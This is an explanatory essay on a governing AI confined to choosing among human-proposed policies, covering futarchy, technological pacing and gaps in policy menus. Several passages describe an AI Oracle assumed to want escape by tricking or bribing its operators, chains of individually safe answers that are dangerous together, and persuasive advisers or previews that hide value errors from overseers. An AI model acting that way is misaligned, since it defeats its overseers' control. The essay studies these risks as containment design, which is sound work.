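# Missing policies when an AI may choose only among human proposals in a fast-changing world

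## How an AI would govern by choosing among policies people propose

A governing AI is an AI system that selects policies for a whole society and can have officials or machines carry them out. A policy here is a public rule, programme or decision, such as a fuel tax, a vaccination programme or the closing of a border. (In machine learning, the word instead means the rule by which a software agent acts.) One safeguard, called the menu restriction, lets the AI choose only from a menu of policies that people propose, without adding its own.

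No single work describes the whole arrangement. Its parts come from research on question-answering AI and from a scheme for letting betting markets decide which laws pass. Both need some adjustment to fit a government.

People disagree about whether an AI should govern at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. They argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he wants people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wants AI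 to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as designing a cancer drug. Sam Altman, who heads the rival company OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

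Many in the industry apparently expect AI to take increasing control of governing bodies and companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this a "silent consensus" in a lecture and urged his audience to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share the view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Anyone who expects some handover has reason to ask what limits should come with it.

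### From proposal to decision

Ministries, legislators, parties or ordinary citizens first submit policies, each specific enough for an official to carry out. Who may submit them is an important constitutional choice, since a list open only to ministers will be much shorter than one open to everybody. Under futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's scheme for government by betting market, anyone willing to pay a deposit could submit a proposal, and would get back ten times the deposit if the proposal passed (BBC Focus, 2009).

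For each proposal, the AI then forecasts how society would fare with the policy and how it would fare without it. It needs both forecasts because a country can grow richer under a bad law for reasons unrelated to the law. In *Futarchy*, Hanson has speculators make these forecasts by betting. One set of bets yields an estimate of national welfare if the proposal passes, another yields an estimate if it does not, and bets lapse if their condition isn't met. Elected representatives define the measure of welfare beforehand, and might start from gross domestic product and add health, leisure, inequality or the state of the environment.

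The AI ranks the proposals by these forecasts and selects the best. If none improves on leaving things alone, the AI selects nothing and the fallback applies, which usually means existing policy continues. Futarchy has the same structure. A proposal becomes law when the market clearly estimates that it would raise expected welfare, and otherwise the law stays as it was.

In a hypothetical example, a welfare index will reach 100 next year under existing policy, and people have submitted three proposals with forecasts of 103, 101 and 97. The AI selects the proposal at 103. If the forecasts had been 99, 98 and 97, it would have selected nothing, and the index would have reached 100 under the fallback of existing policy. Now suppose that a fourth policy, which nobody submitted, would bring the index to 120. The AI still has to choose from the three submitted proposals, even if it can forecast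 this result.

In futarchy, speculators only forecast, and a fixed rule uses their market prices to decide which policies become law. A governing AI both forecasts and applies the standard for ranking the predicted outcomes. Even if elected representatives write that standard, the AI has to interpret it and may pursue something other than what they meant.

The technical proposal most similar to the menu restriction addresses this worry. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape confinement, and that at least one possible answer would get it released, for instance by tricking or bribing the people in charge. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" must choose from a list that contains no answer its designers think could lead to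 escape, so it cannot give the escaping answer even though it would prefer to. The formal version of the list also includes a blank answer, which corresponds to the fallback.

One of their examples already looks a little like government. The operators have a list of research projects in machine learning, biotechnology, economics and so on, and ask the Oracle which is most likely to succeed. They fund the project it names and another drawn at random from the list. Later they reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one, which they can judge entirely subjectively.

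This design is weaker in some respects when used to govern a state rather than in a laboratory. The Oracle's designers vet every answer for safety, whereas people propose policies because they want them adopted, and may never have considered what a very capable AI could do with them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that the Oracle pursue only the reward for its next answer. An Oracle with longer-term aims might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. A governing AI selects policies year after year, and their effects accumulate in the same society.

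### Why anyone would confine a capable AI this way

Restricting the AI to a list of human proposals can mean choosing a policy that scores 103 when the AI could find one that scores 120. The reason to restrict it anyway is that the AI may have a value error, meaning a difference between what it pursues and what people would want on reflection. The difference need not be large, and the AI need not be hostile to anyone. Its designers may have captured health, income and safety rather well but forgotten something else.

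An omission of this sort does little harm while the AI chooses among ordinary options, but much more once the AI can search through everything possible. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives two examples. An AI whose only task is to win money on the stock market has no reason to avoid crashing the market. An AI told to reduce cancer rates could do so by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. Both results would satisfy the instructions but be unacceptable to the people who gave them.

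The same problem would arise in a government if the designers of its AI gave weight to public safety and none to privacy. Ordinary proposals on policing include more patrols, better street lighting and perhaps cameras in railway stations. These differ somewhat in how much they reduce privacy. The AI would ignore those differences, so it might make the modest mistake of choosing the cameras when people would have preferred the lighting. But an AI free to devise its own policy could go as far as continuous recording inside every home. Each further step would add a little safety, and the AI would have no reason to stop because it gives no weight to the lost privacy. Powerful search makes a small error in values dangerous because it finds the policies where that error matters most.

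People rarely propose recording every home, because they care about privacy even if the AI's designers forgot it, they would have to live under the policy, and most of them would have to defend it to their neighbours. The menu of proposals therefore contains some information about human values that the AI's own aims lack. (Taylor's quantilizer uses a similar idea, favouring actions that a person would be likely to take.) This protection is incomplete, because governments have proposed and carried out atrocities, and a menu open to everyone will include cruel and stupid policies. An AI might select one of them if its values are wrong in a way that favours it.

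Another argument for the menu restriction is political. Castro quotes Amodei as saying society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Under the restriction, no policy takes effect unless some person wanted it enough to propose it, so people still write their own laws. This requirement is much weaker than a majority vote, and it would hardly satisfy Amodei or Altman.

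### Advising, drafting and forbidding

The menu restriction is easy to confuse with other ways of combining human and machine judgement. These arrangements differ in who writes the options and who decides, and therefore in what happens to a policy that no person has thought of.

| Arrangement | Who writes the options | Who decides | A policy no person has thought of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu restriction | People | The AI | Unavailable |
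| Advising | Mostly people | People | Available if the AI mentions it and people adopt it |
| Drafting for approval | The AI | People | Available if the AI drafts it and people approve |
| Anything not forbidden | The AI | The AI | Available unless a prohibition covers it |

Governments have already begun to give AI an advisory role. The United Arab Emirates announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies, analysing their decisions in real time and giving technical advice, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the same role. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, likewise said that technology will support every stage of public purchasing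 but people will make the decisions, according to Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page. The safety of an AI adviser depends on the people it advises recognising bad advice, which a sufficiently persuasive system could make difficult.

Congressional staff in the United States already use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reported complaints from congressional lawyers that repairing such drafts takes longer than drafting from scratch. A far more capable AI's errors would be harder to see. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses AI systems with a "preview" function, which describe what they are about to do. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, doubts that a preview would reveal an error in the AI's values,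 because the AI has to summarise a big, complicated future and can only draw attention to features it knows might bother people. An AI that doesn't know how it is wrong about human values would leave out the detail that matters.

The menu restriction avoids this particular difficulty because human judgement comes in before the AI has done any searching. A person who proposes a policy does not have to detect a flaw that an AI has overlooked in its own work. (An AI that suggests entries for people to adopt as their own would fall somewhere between drafting and the menu.)

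Letting the AI do anything not forbidden is the most permissive of these arrangements. It resembles what Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own in the world in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives, but with a list of prohibitions. To write adequate prohibitions, people have to think of every terrible policy in advance, because the AI may adopt any they overlook and cause a catastrophe. If the AI must instead choose from a menu of human proposals, people have to think of the good policies. The AI may not use a policy that nobody has proposed, so a problem can remain unsolved until someone proposes the answer.

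### Workers that anyone can copy in an afternoon

In a settled society the second kind of oversight is usually tolerable, because people have had generations to work out which policies their problems call for. It becomes a problem when something happens that existing policies weren't designed to handle.

Suppose a company develops software that does most office jobs as well as a trained employee. Making a copy takes an afternoon, and the copy can start work the same evening. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that exact reproduction is one of the most basic features of software, provided there is hardware to run it, and that companies can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

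The governing AI in this society chooses among tax, labour and voting policies written by people who assumed that workers take about two decades to raise and cannot be copied.

One policy people propose is a basic income, a tax-funded payment of the same amount to every person. If companies keep copying AI workers until a worker earns no more than a copy costs to run, wages could fall toward the price of computing power and electricity, which may be less than a human needs to survive. If the copies have as strong a claim to the income as humans do, the number of claimants grows as fast as companies make copies. Shulman and Bostrom expect that this could quickly exhaust public funds, and that an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

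The proposed labour laws also have problems when applied to digital workers. A limit on weekly hours protects a person who gets tired, but an employer who reaches the limit with one digital worker can start another. Notice periods and severance pay are designed for workers who go on living after they are dismissed, but Shulman and Bostrom foresee economic pressure to erase "obsolete" digital minds very frequently and run the newest edition on the same hardware.

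If every copy of a digital mind has a vote, whoever can afford the most copies will win elections. Bostrom and Shulman conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists the same question as still open in its *Project Ideas* (2024). Denying digital minds the vote would prevent elections from being bought this way, but it could leave most of the population without any say.

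Wages could collapse whether or not digital workers have moral standing. The copies' claims to a stipend and a vote become serious only if they do have it, either because they are conscious or because they count as persons for some other reason. Shulman and Bostrom treat this as a real possibility.

Better policies are conceivable. Shulman and Bostrom mention several by analogy with what human societies would do if people could duplicate themselves: whoever makes a copy might have to share a single vote with it, post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. This is an easy case, because ideas already in print are easier to put on a menu than a policy nobody has imagined. But suppose nobody in this society has submitted anything like them. The menu then contains no adequate policy, meaning one that handles the situation well enough by the standards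 of the people affected. The AI forecasts the effects of each entry and finds that all would turn out badly. It can select the least bad, or select nothing and let the fallback keep in force laws that no longer work.

An AI freed from the menu could introduce the shared vote or the bond, but it could also introduce something much worse. Digital minds may cost far less to keep alive than people do. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if a stipend were divided to give equal benefits, the money that gives a human a day of life would give a digital mind a year. An AI that counted years of life, and gave slightly too little weight to existing humans, could reasonably conclude that public money should go to copies of digital minds. Hardly any human would propose that. Is this society safer, then, if the AI must choose from a menu that includes no policies about copying, and how much harm from the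 missing policies should its people accept in exchange?

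## Why rule-making lags behind technology, and what faster change does to the lag

Whether the AI has an adequate policy to choose from depends partly on how quickly people can propose new ones when the world changes. Legal scholars have long studied a related issue, the pacing problem, which is the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. They had legislatures, agencies and courts in mind, so some of their findings do not apply to a governing AI, which might choose a policy in seconds.

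### From Collingridge's dilemma to the pacing problem

Much of the discussion goes back to David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling (2018) recount the dilemma he described in their paper *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In a technology's early stages, people can still control it but cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time these consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

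For example, when cars were rare, a city could have restricted them easily, but its officials had little reason to expect smog. By the time the smog came, people had built suburbs that nobody could reach without a car.

This dilemma would exist even if technology advanced at a steady rate, because people learn about a technology and come to depend on it over the same years. Later writers worried about the rate itself. Larry Downes wrote in a 2009 book that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer (2018) quotes this line in The Bridge when describing the pacing problem.

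Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, collected evidence that the gap was widening. Computing power and biological knowledge had grown exponentially for decades, while American legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to respond. Thierer adds that the public wants new technology to arrive quickly and soon expects more of it. He is less worried about the gap than most, and thinks people who favour innovation have some reason to see it as a "pacing benefit", because slow regulators leave inventors alone. But he accepts that some technologies are dangerous enough to need oversight.

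### Late information, slow procedure and entrenched interests

Rules lag partly because officials lack information. Companies know more than officials do about the technology they are developing. They can also pay higher salaries and so attract the best people, as Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) note in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. But even developers often cannot foresee the consequences of their technology. When the United States funded military research on computer networks in the 1960s, hardly anyone could have predicted how the internet would affect newspapers or friendships.

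*Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* (Kaminski, 2023) describes how people debate policy with an imagined setting in mind, and how a new technology can change that setting. In the earlier example of copied workers, the people who wrote the labour laws pictured employees who get tired and go home. Someone with the wrong picture could submit dozens of policies and still miss the one that is needed.

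Procedure adds delay even after everybody understands the problem. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon suspected that at least half of all chemicals would cause cancer in some animal at a high enough dose, which made the ban unworkable, but Congress did not update it until 1996. Voluntary rules can be slow too. An international standard for managing AI risks took four to five years to develop. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considered that far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

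Lawmakers sometimes build the delay into the law itself. A volume co-edited by Marchant describes how Congress tied the duties of states with polluted air to a particular ozone limit, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep that limit up to date. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the duties no longer made sense.

Entrenched interests are the remaining cause of the lag. Companies lobby to keep the subsidies and tax loopholes they benefit from, and customers object when a government threatens something they use every day. Technologies also come to depend on one another. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. But they doubt that only outsiders such as politicians can control a technology, since the researchers developing it can also change its direction.

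Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open, and preferred systems made of many small units to a few very large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. These measures would keep later corrections practical, giving people more time to work out what they should be.

A governing AI would remove much of the procedural delay, because it could adopt a policy as soon as someone submitted it. It might also be less swayed by lobbying, although companies could still lobby the people who write the proposals. The shortage of information would be harder to overcome. Even if the AI understood a new technology perfectly, it could choose only among human proposals, so it could not act on that understanding until a person knew enough to propose a suitable policy.

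### Many new technologies need no new rules

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses thinks complaints about law falling behind technology are often careless. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), she points out that existing law already covers conduct involving new devices. Killing someone is murder whatever the weapon, and the driver of the latest car must obey the ordinary rules of the road. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she also criticises the metaphor of a race, which treats law and technology as if the progress of each could be measured. Electric can openers, for example, save time but require no change in the law, so nobody can say how far "behind" the law is on them.

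Courts can settle many of the remaining doubts. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract takes effect if one party accepts it by telex, an early system for sending typed messages. Existing cases had one rule for letters and another for telephone calls, and a telex was written like a letter but instantaneous like a call. The court chose the telephone rule, and no legislature had to act. Long before aeroplanes, another judge considered the old doctrine that a landowner owns the air above a field up to the heavens. He declined to apply it so literally because it would make a balloonist liable to the owner of every field he passed over.

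Bennett Moses does accept that technology causes legal problems when it makes new conduct possible. A new activity may need special laws, as railways did. People may not know whether an old rule covers it, or the rule may cover too much or too little. The Australian parliament, for instance, had to add computer programs to the definition of a "literary work" to give them copyright protection. A rule can also lose its justification. Governments allocate radio frequencies because signals on the same frequency interfere, and this reason would weaken if devices could share a frequency without interference.

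*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the criticism further. It describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which wonder gives way to fear and then to brittle legislation that protects established companies and discourages experiments. It argues that the general-purpose tools of the common law (the law that judges develop case by case) are usually better.

This is a good argument where one person harms another and the victim can sue. It is less convincing for problems like an election that someone can win by copying voters, since a judge could hardly create a new voting system in a lawsuit. Bennett Moses herself calls the common law slow and piecemeal, and says it cannot find the best solution to every problem on its own.

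Regulators have a fairly encouraging record. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, looks back over about forty years and concludes that the tension Collingridge identified is real, but that regulators have often managed it. Even a very new technology tends to do harm through familiar physical processes that officials already know how to limit, such as the release of air pollutants. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they started to clean them up, but controls did eventually catch up.

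Regulators have had more trouble with newly identified causes of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and capabilities that are broad and hard to define. General-purpose AI seems to fit at least the last two descriptions. According to the article, catching up later counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

Rule-makers do fall behind when a technology makes something newly possible that existing law handles badly and courts cannot fix, but law does not always lag. The delay is dangerous when the harm is permanent. In a society with a governing AI, many inventions would leave no gap in the menu of proposals, because existing law, the fallback, would handle them well enough. A gap would open when a technology made an assumption behind existing law false and nobody had yet proposed a replacement.

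### A century of change in a decade

All this experience comes from a world where technology changes at roughly the speed people are used to. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Their argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Each year, developers make AI models of a given ability about 10 times cheaper to run, and the computing power available for running them grows about 2.5 times. This allows 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many AI researchers each year. AI research effort is negligible at first, but once it equals human effort, growing 25-fold a year would quickly make it most of the total.

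The argument assumes that these trends last until AI reaches human level in research, and that more research effort keeps producing discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect limits eventually, and estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before power supply and other constraints stop the growth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold speed-up by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen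 a much riskier course.

The danger comes from uneven acceleration, in which technology speeds up and people don't. If everything had sped up equally, Kennedy and his advisers would also have thought and talked ten times faster. They could have done as much in his 20 minutes as they normally would in three hours and twenty minutes, and history would have followed the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an equivalent version in which the century keeps its real length but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each development, and would still have to respond to all of them.

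The effect on rule-making is easy to calculate. Suppose that a rule takes *T* years to make at today's speed, that technology changes *s* times faster than today, and that people make rules *p* times faster. While they work on the rule, the world goes through

*T* × *s* / *p*

years' worth of change, measured at today's rate. A three-year legislative process now spans three years' worth. If technology and law-making both speed up tenfold, the answer is still 3 × 10 / 10 = 3. But if only technology speeds up, it becomes 3 × 10 / 1 = 30. That is like drafting a law on telecommunications in 1995 and having it take effect in 2025, after the arrival of smartphones and social media.

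A governing AI would shorten *T*. If it adopted policies on the day people submitted them, perhaps only one of the three years would remain, because people would still need time to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and write a proposal. At ten times the speed, that year would still contain a decade's worth of change.

Faster change also shortens the period in which people both understand a technology and can still control it. If a product's harm becomes apparent after four years and the product is too entrenched to control after ten, lawmakers have six years to act, which is plenty for a three-year process. If the product spreads ten times faster, the harm becomes apparent after about five months and the product is entrenched after a year. Lawmakers who begin as soon as they see the harm will then finish more than two years too late.

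Some harms would not appear any sooner if technology changed faster. If a new material causes cancer twenty years after exposure, doctors would still need about twenty years to see the cases. At ten times the current pace, industry would go through two centuries' worth of change in that time.

### What could slow the change or speed up the rules

Physical experiments are one reason to doubt that everything will happen so fast, since no amount of intelligence could complete a five-year drug trial in a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the most acceleration in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

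In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models how much intelligence can speed up research. A simulated researcher repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it recognises the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* are productive. Its chance of choosing well is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*. A superintelligent researcher with β = 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as an ordinary one with β = 0.1, and its advantage shrinks as *r* rises. Intelligence improves the choice of tests but doesn't make any test shorter. When each test took 100 times as long, even a perfect chooser's total time rose from 9.4 units to 902.

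Luuk chose the length of the tests, so the simulation does not show how slow real laboratories will be. The simulated researcher also tests one hypothesis at a time, while a rich country could run thousands of experiments at once. Still, the model is a good reason to expect *s* to differ greatly between fields. Rules on hospitals might remain adequate for years while rules on software or finance become obsolete within months. If the fastest field were also a dangerous one, its outdated rules could do harm even if change were slow on average.

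Institutions can also slow technology down. When Luuk required authorisation for some steps in a purely digital setting, the superintelligent researcher's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Real approval procedures also slow things down, and the delay can be harmful. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice. But such procedures protect people from a new technology only if someone has already required approval for it, and governments may not want to keep them if rivals move faster.

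Slow adoption would give lawmakers more time in many ordinary cases. Companies have to retrain staff and replace old equipment before an invention changes how most people work, and lawmakers can wait until then to pass a labour law. But some inventions, such as a new weapon or a powerful hacking tool, could require a response when only one group has them.

AI advisers might speed up the people who make the rules. If officials and citizens could work three times as fast, the three-year process would span ten years' worth of change instead of thirty. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that superintelligent advisers could help a lot, but that the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still limit good decision-making. An adviser can summarise a thousand pages in a minute, but the minister still has to understand the summary well enough to decide, and the parliament may not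 meet until autumn. Governments could change some of these schedules in advance, at least those that exist out of habit and don't protect anyone.

Governments can also move quickly without such help. Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April 2026, which caused concern in Washington and Brussels. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to establish a classified process for evaluating advanced models (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Sixty days is far shorter than a three-year legislative process, but if technology changed ten times faster, those 60 days would bring as much change as more than a year and a half does now.

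The June order lets companies submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that this closely resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. Officials could move within weeks partly because others had already worked out what such a review might look like. They would not have had this head start on a problem for which nobody had yet thought of a policy.

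## What it means for a policy to be missing from the menu

Any menu leaves out most of the policies a government could carry out, and this usually does little harm. In the earlier example, the best of three proposals would raise a welfare index to 103, while a policy that nobody submitted would raise it to 120. People who would have been content with 102 miss out on 17 points but still get an adequate policy. A coverage gap is more serious, because neither the menu nor the fallback provides an adequate policy for the situation, although one is feasible.

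If one index measured everything people cared about, they could name the lowest score they would accept as adequate. There would be a coverage gap exactly when

*best score on the menu* < *lowest adequate score* ≤ *best feasible score*,

counting the fallback as part of the menu. With scores of 103 and 120, there is a gap if people need at least 110. There is none if they need only 102, because the menu is good enough, and none if they need 125, because no policy would be. "Feasible" means that the state could carry out the policy in time with the money, staff and technology it has. It does not mean that anyone has thought of it.

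### Five ways to end up in a gap

In the society with copyable workers, a policy could be missing from the menu because nobody notices the problem it would address. Suppose everyone worries about wages, and every proposal concerns wages. Nobody has realized that a company that can copy a worker can also copy a voter. The menu therefore contains nothing about elections, and people discover the problem when a company uses copied voters to win an election.

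After that election, everybody knows about the problem, but perhaps nobody can imagine the remedy. Some people propose that every copy should vote, and others propose that none should. Nobody thinks of having each copy share a single vote with its original.

Other remedies are proposed too late. If companies had to post a bond before making a copy, the money would be available for the copy's needs. But if someone proposes this rule after companies have made fifty million copies, none of those copies will have a bond.

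Officials may also screen out a good proposal that someone submitted in time. If the panel that vets proposals includes the companies that do the copying, it might reject a plan to limit copying with permits. Even a well-meant safety check on policies, like the one on the answers available to Armstrong and O'Rorke's Oracle, would sometimes remove the policy that people needed.

Finally, a policy can be on the menu but fit only roughly. A levy on every worker a company hires would raise money from copying, but it would charge as much for a copy that runs for ten minutes as for one that runs for a year. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) gives an example of the loss a rough fit can cause. An investor does not realise that exchange rates can change, so he cannot write a contract that depends on the rate. One asset pays 4 if the rate is favourable and nothing otherwise. Another pays 6 if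 the rate is unfavourable and nothing otherwise. Both rates are equally likely, so he always takes the second asset, which is worth 3 on average. A contract that switched between the assets would be worth (4 + 6) / 2 = 5. If he needed at least 4, he would be in a coverage gap even though a contract combining the two available assets would meet his need.

| Why there is no adequate policy | Would more time help? | Would more proposers help? |
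|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed the problem | Only if something draws attention to it | Yes, if they see the world differently |
| Nobody has imagined the remedy | Often | Yes, since one person's idea is enough |
| The proposal comes too late | Yes | Only if they start sooner or share the work |
| Officials screen the proposal out | No | Rarely, since they face the same officials |
| The policy fits only roughly | Yes, since people can revise it | Yes, if they know the details |

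Adding proposers helps more when they think differently from one another. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of thinking of the shared vote, independently of the others. A thousand proposers would then all miss it 37% of the time, and five thousand would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But real proposers read the same news and often have similar training. If they all picture a worker as someone who goes home in the evening, adding thousands more may help very little.

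### Being unsure and being unaware

A policy may be missing from the menu because nobody has noticed the problem or imagined the remedy. The cause is then unawareness, which means not having conceived of a possibility at all, rather than uncertainty about it. An official who is unsure whether companies will copy voters can put the chance at 10%, estimate the damage and draft a law in case it happens. She can do none of this if the possibility has never occurred to her, and asking her how likely it is would make her aware of it.

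Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) counts a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. An expert who knows about something but forgets it at the crucial moment is therefore also unaware of it, and a reminder would be enough to help her.

One of their examples comes from Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist must decide whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus or to keep uprooting the cactus by hand. She is unsure whether the moth will eat it. But she is unaware that the moth might eat native plants instead, and also unaware of other remedies, such as a chemical that targets the cactus. (In the real case, the moth eradicated the cactus.)

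Economists found it surprisingly hard to fit unawareness into their usual models, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini explain why in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998). The usual model starts with a list of states, each describing one way the world might be. A person knows something if it is true in every state he considers possible.

They imagine someone who is having a house built and has not foreseen that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. They make three assumptions about such a person:

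- He does not know about the regulation, and does not know that he does not know.
- He cannot know that he is unaware of this particular regulation, since knowing it would make him aware.
- He is also unaware of the possibility that he is unaware of it.

Each assumption seems hard to deny, but in the usual model they together imply that he is never unaware of the regulation. Suppose he is unaware of it, and let *R* be the statement "he is unaware of the regulation". By the third assumption he is unaware of *R*, so by the first he does not know that he does not know *R*. But by the second assumption he never knows *R*, so "he does not know *R*" is true in every state. In the usual model people know whatever is true in every state, so he must know that he does not know *R*, which is a contradiction.

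A weaker version of the model is little better. It assumes only that a person knows obvious truths about the things he is aware of, such as that a regulation either exists or doesn't. Dekel and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They trace the problem to using one list of states for two incompatible purposes, describing what could really happen and describing what the person thinks could happen. The homeowner's own list should leave out the regulation, and they sketch a model that avoids the contradiction by giving him a separate list. A later reply, *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), argues that their theorem does not rule out standard models in general. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason to think that such models fail for two of them.

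A government that wants to check its menu needs a list of things that might happen, whoever is right about the formal models. If the proposers write the list, the menu will probably seem fairly complete, because they had the same possibilities in mind when they wrote the policies. A governing AI may have a much longer list. It could foresee copied voters years in advance and still have no suitable policy to select when they appear, if no human has proposed one.

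In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025), a buyer similarly writes a menu of contracts without having conceived of suppliers with very high costs. A buyer who thinks a unit costs at most $2 might offer $25 for ten units. A supplier with costs of $3 a unit would lose $5 and decline, while a supplier with lower costs than the buyer imagined would gladly accept. The model is about procurement, but if the same holds for policies, menus will fail mainly in situations that are harder than the menu writers imagined.

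### What a discovery does to old beliefs

People eventually become aware of some of what they missed and then have to decide how much of their earlier thinking still holds. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, distinguish several kinds of discovery, including new outcomes and new actions. When syphilis arrived, Europeans discovered a new outcome of sex. Enrico Fermi's 1942 nuclear chain reaction was a new action with familiar outcomes, such as electricity and explosions. In a coverage gap, discovering an outcome reveals a problem, and discovering an action may supply a remedy.

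People can also discover a new link between a familiar action and a familiar outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that bred in the bowls spread yellow fever. A governing AI that understood mosquitoes could have stopped this if emptying the bowls had been on the menu. Someone could have proposed that just because the bowls were untidy, without knowing it had anything to do with yellow fever, and the policy would not have been missing.

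Discovering a new outcome changes the possibilities differently from discovering a new policy. If there are two policies, each with two possible outcomes, things can turn out in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. Adding a third possible outcome for each policy raises this to 3 × 3 = 9, of which five are new. Adding a third policy instead raises it to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, by splitting each of the original four possibilities in two.

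Karni and Vierø show how beliefs should change if a discovery does not alter people's preferences between plans that differ only in the old possibilities. Suppose that officials give the government a 60% chance of winning the next election and the opposition 40%. They then realise that a company could win with copied voters, and give this a 20% chance. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, they divide the remaining 80% in the old ratio, which gives the government 48% and the opposition 32%. If they later learned that the company could not win, ordinary Bayesian updating would take them back to 60% and 40%, which explains the rule's name.

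The rule gives the officials no way to arrive at the figure of 20%. Karni and Vierø accept this, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine people's initial beliefs either. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the approach to discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities.

Where the rule holds, people can keep their old judgements and concentrate on the new problem. But Steele and Stefánsson argue that it often fails. In one of their examples, someone sees his partner enter his best friend's house and concludes that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise party for him. He should now think an affair less likely relative to ordinary friendship, even though he had already thought of both possibilities.

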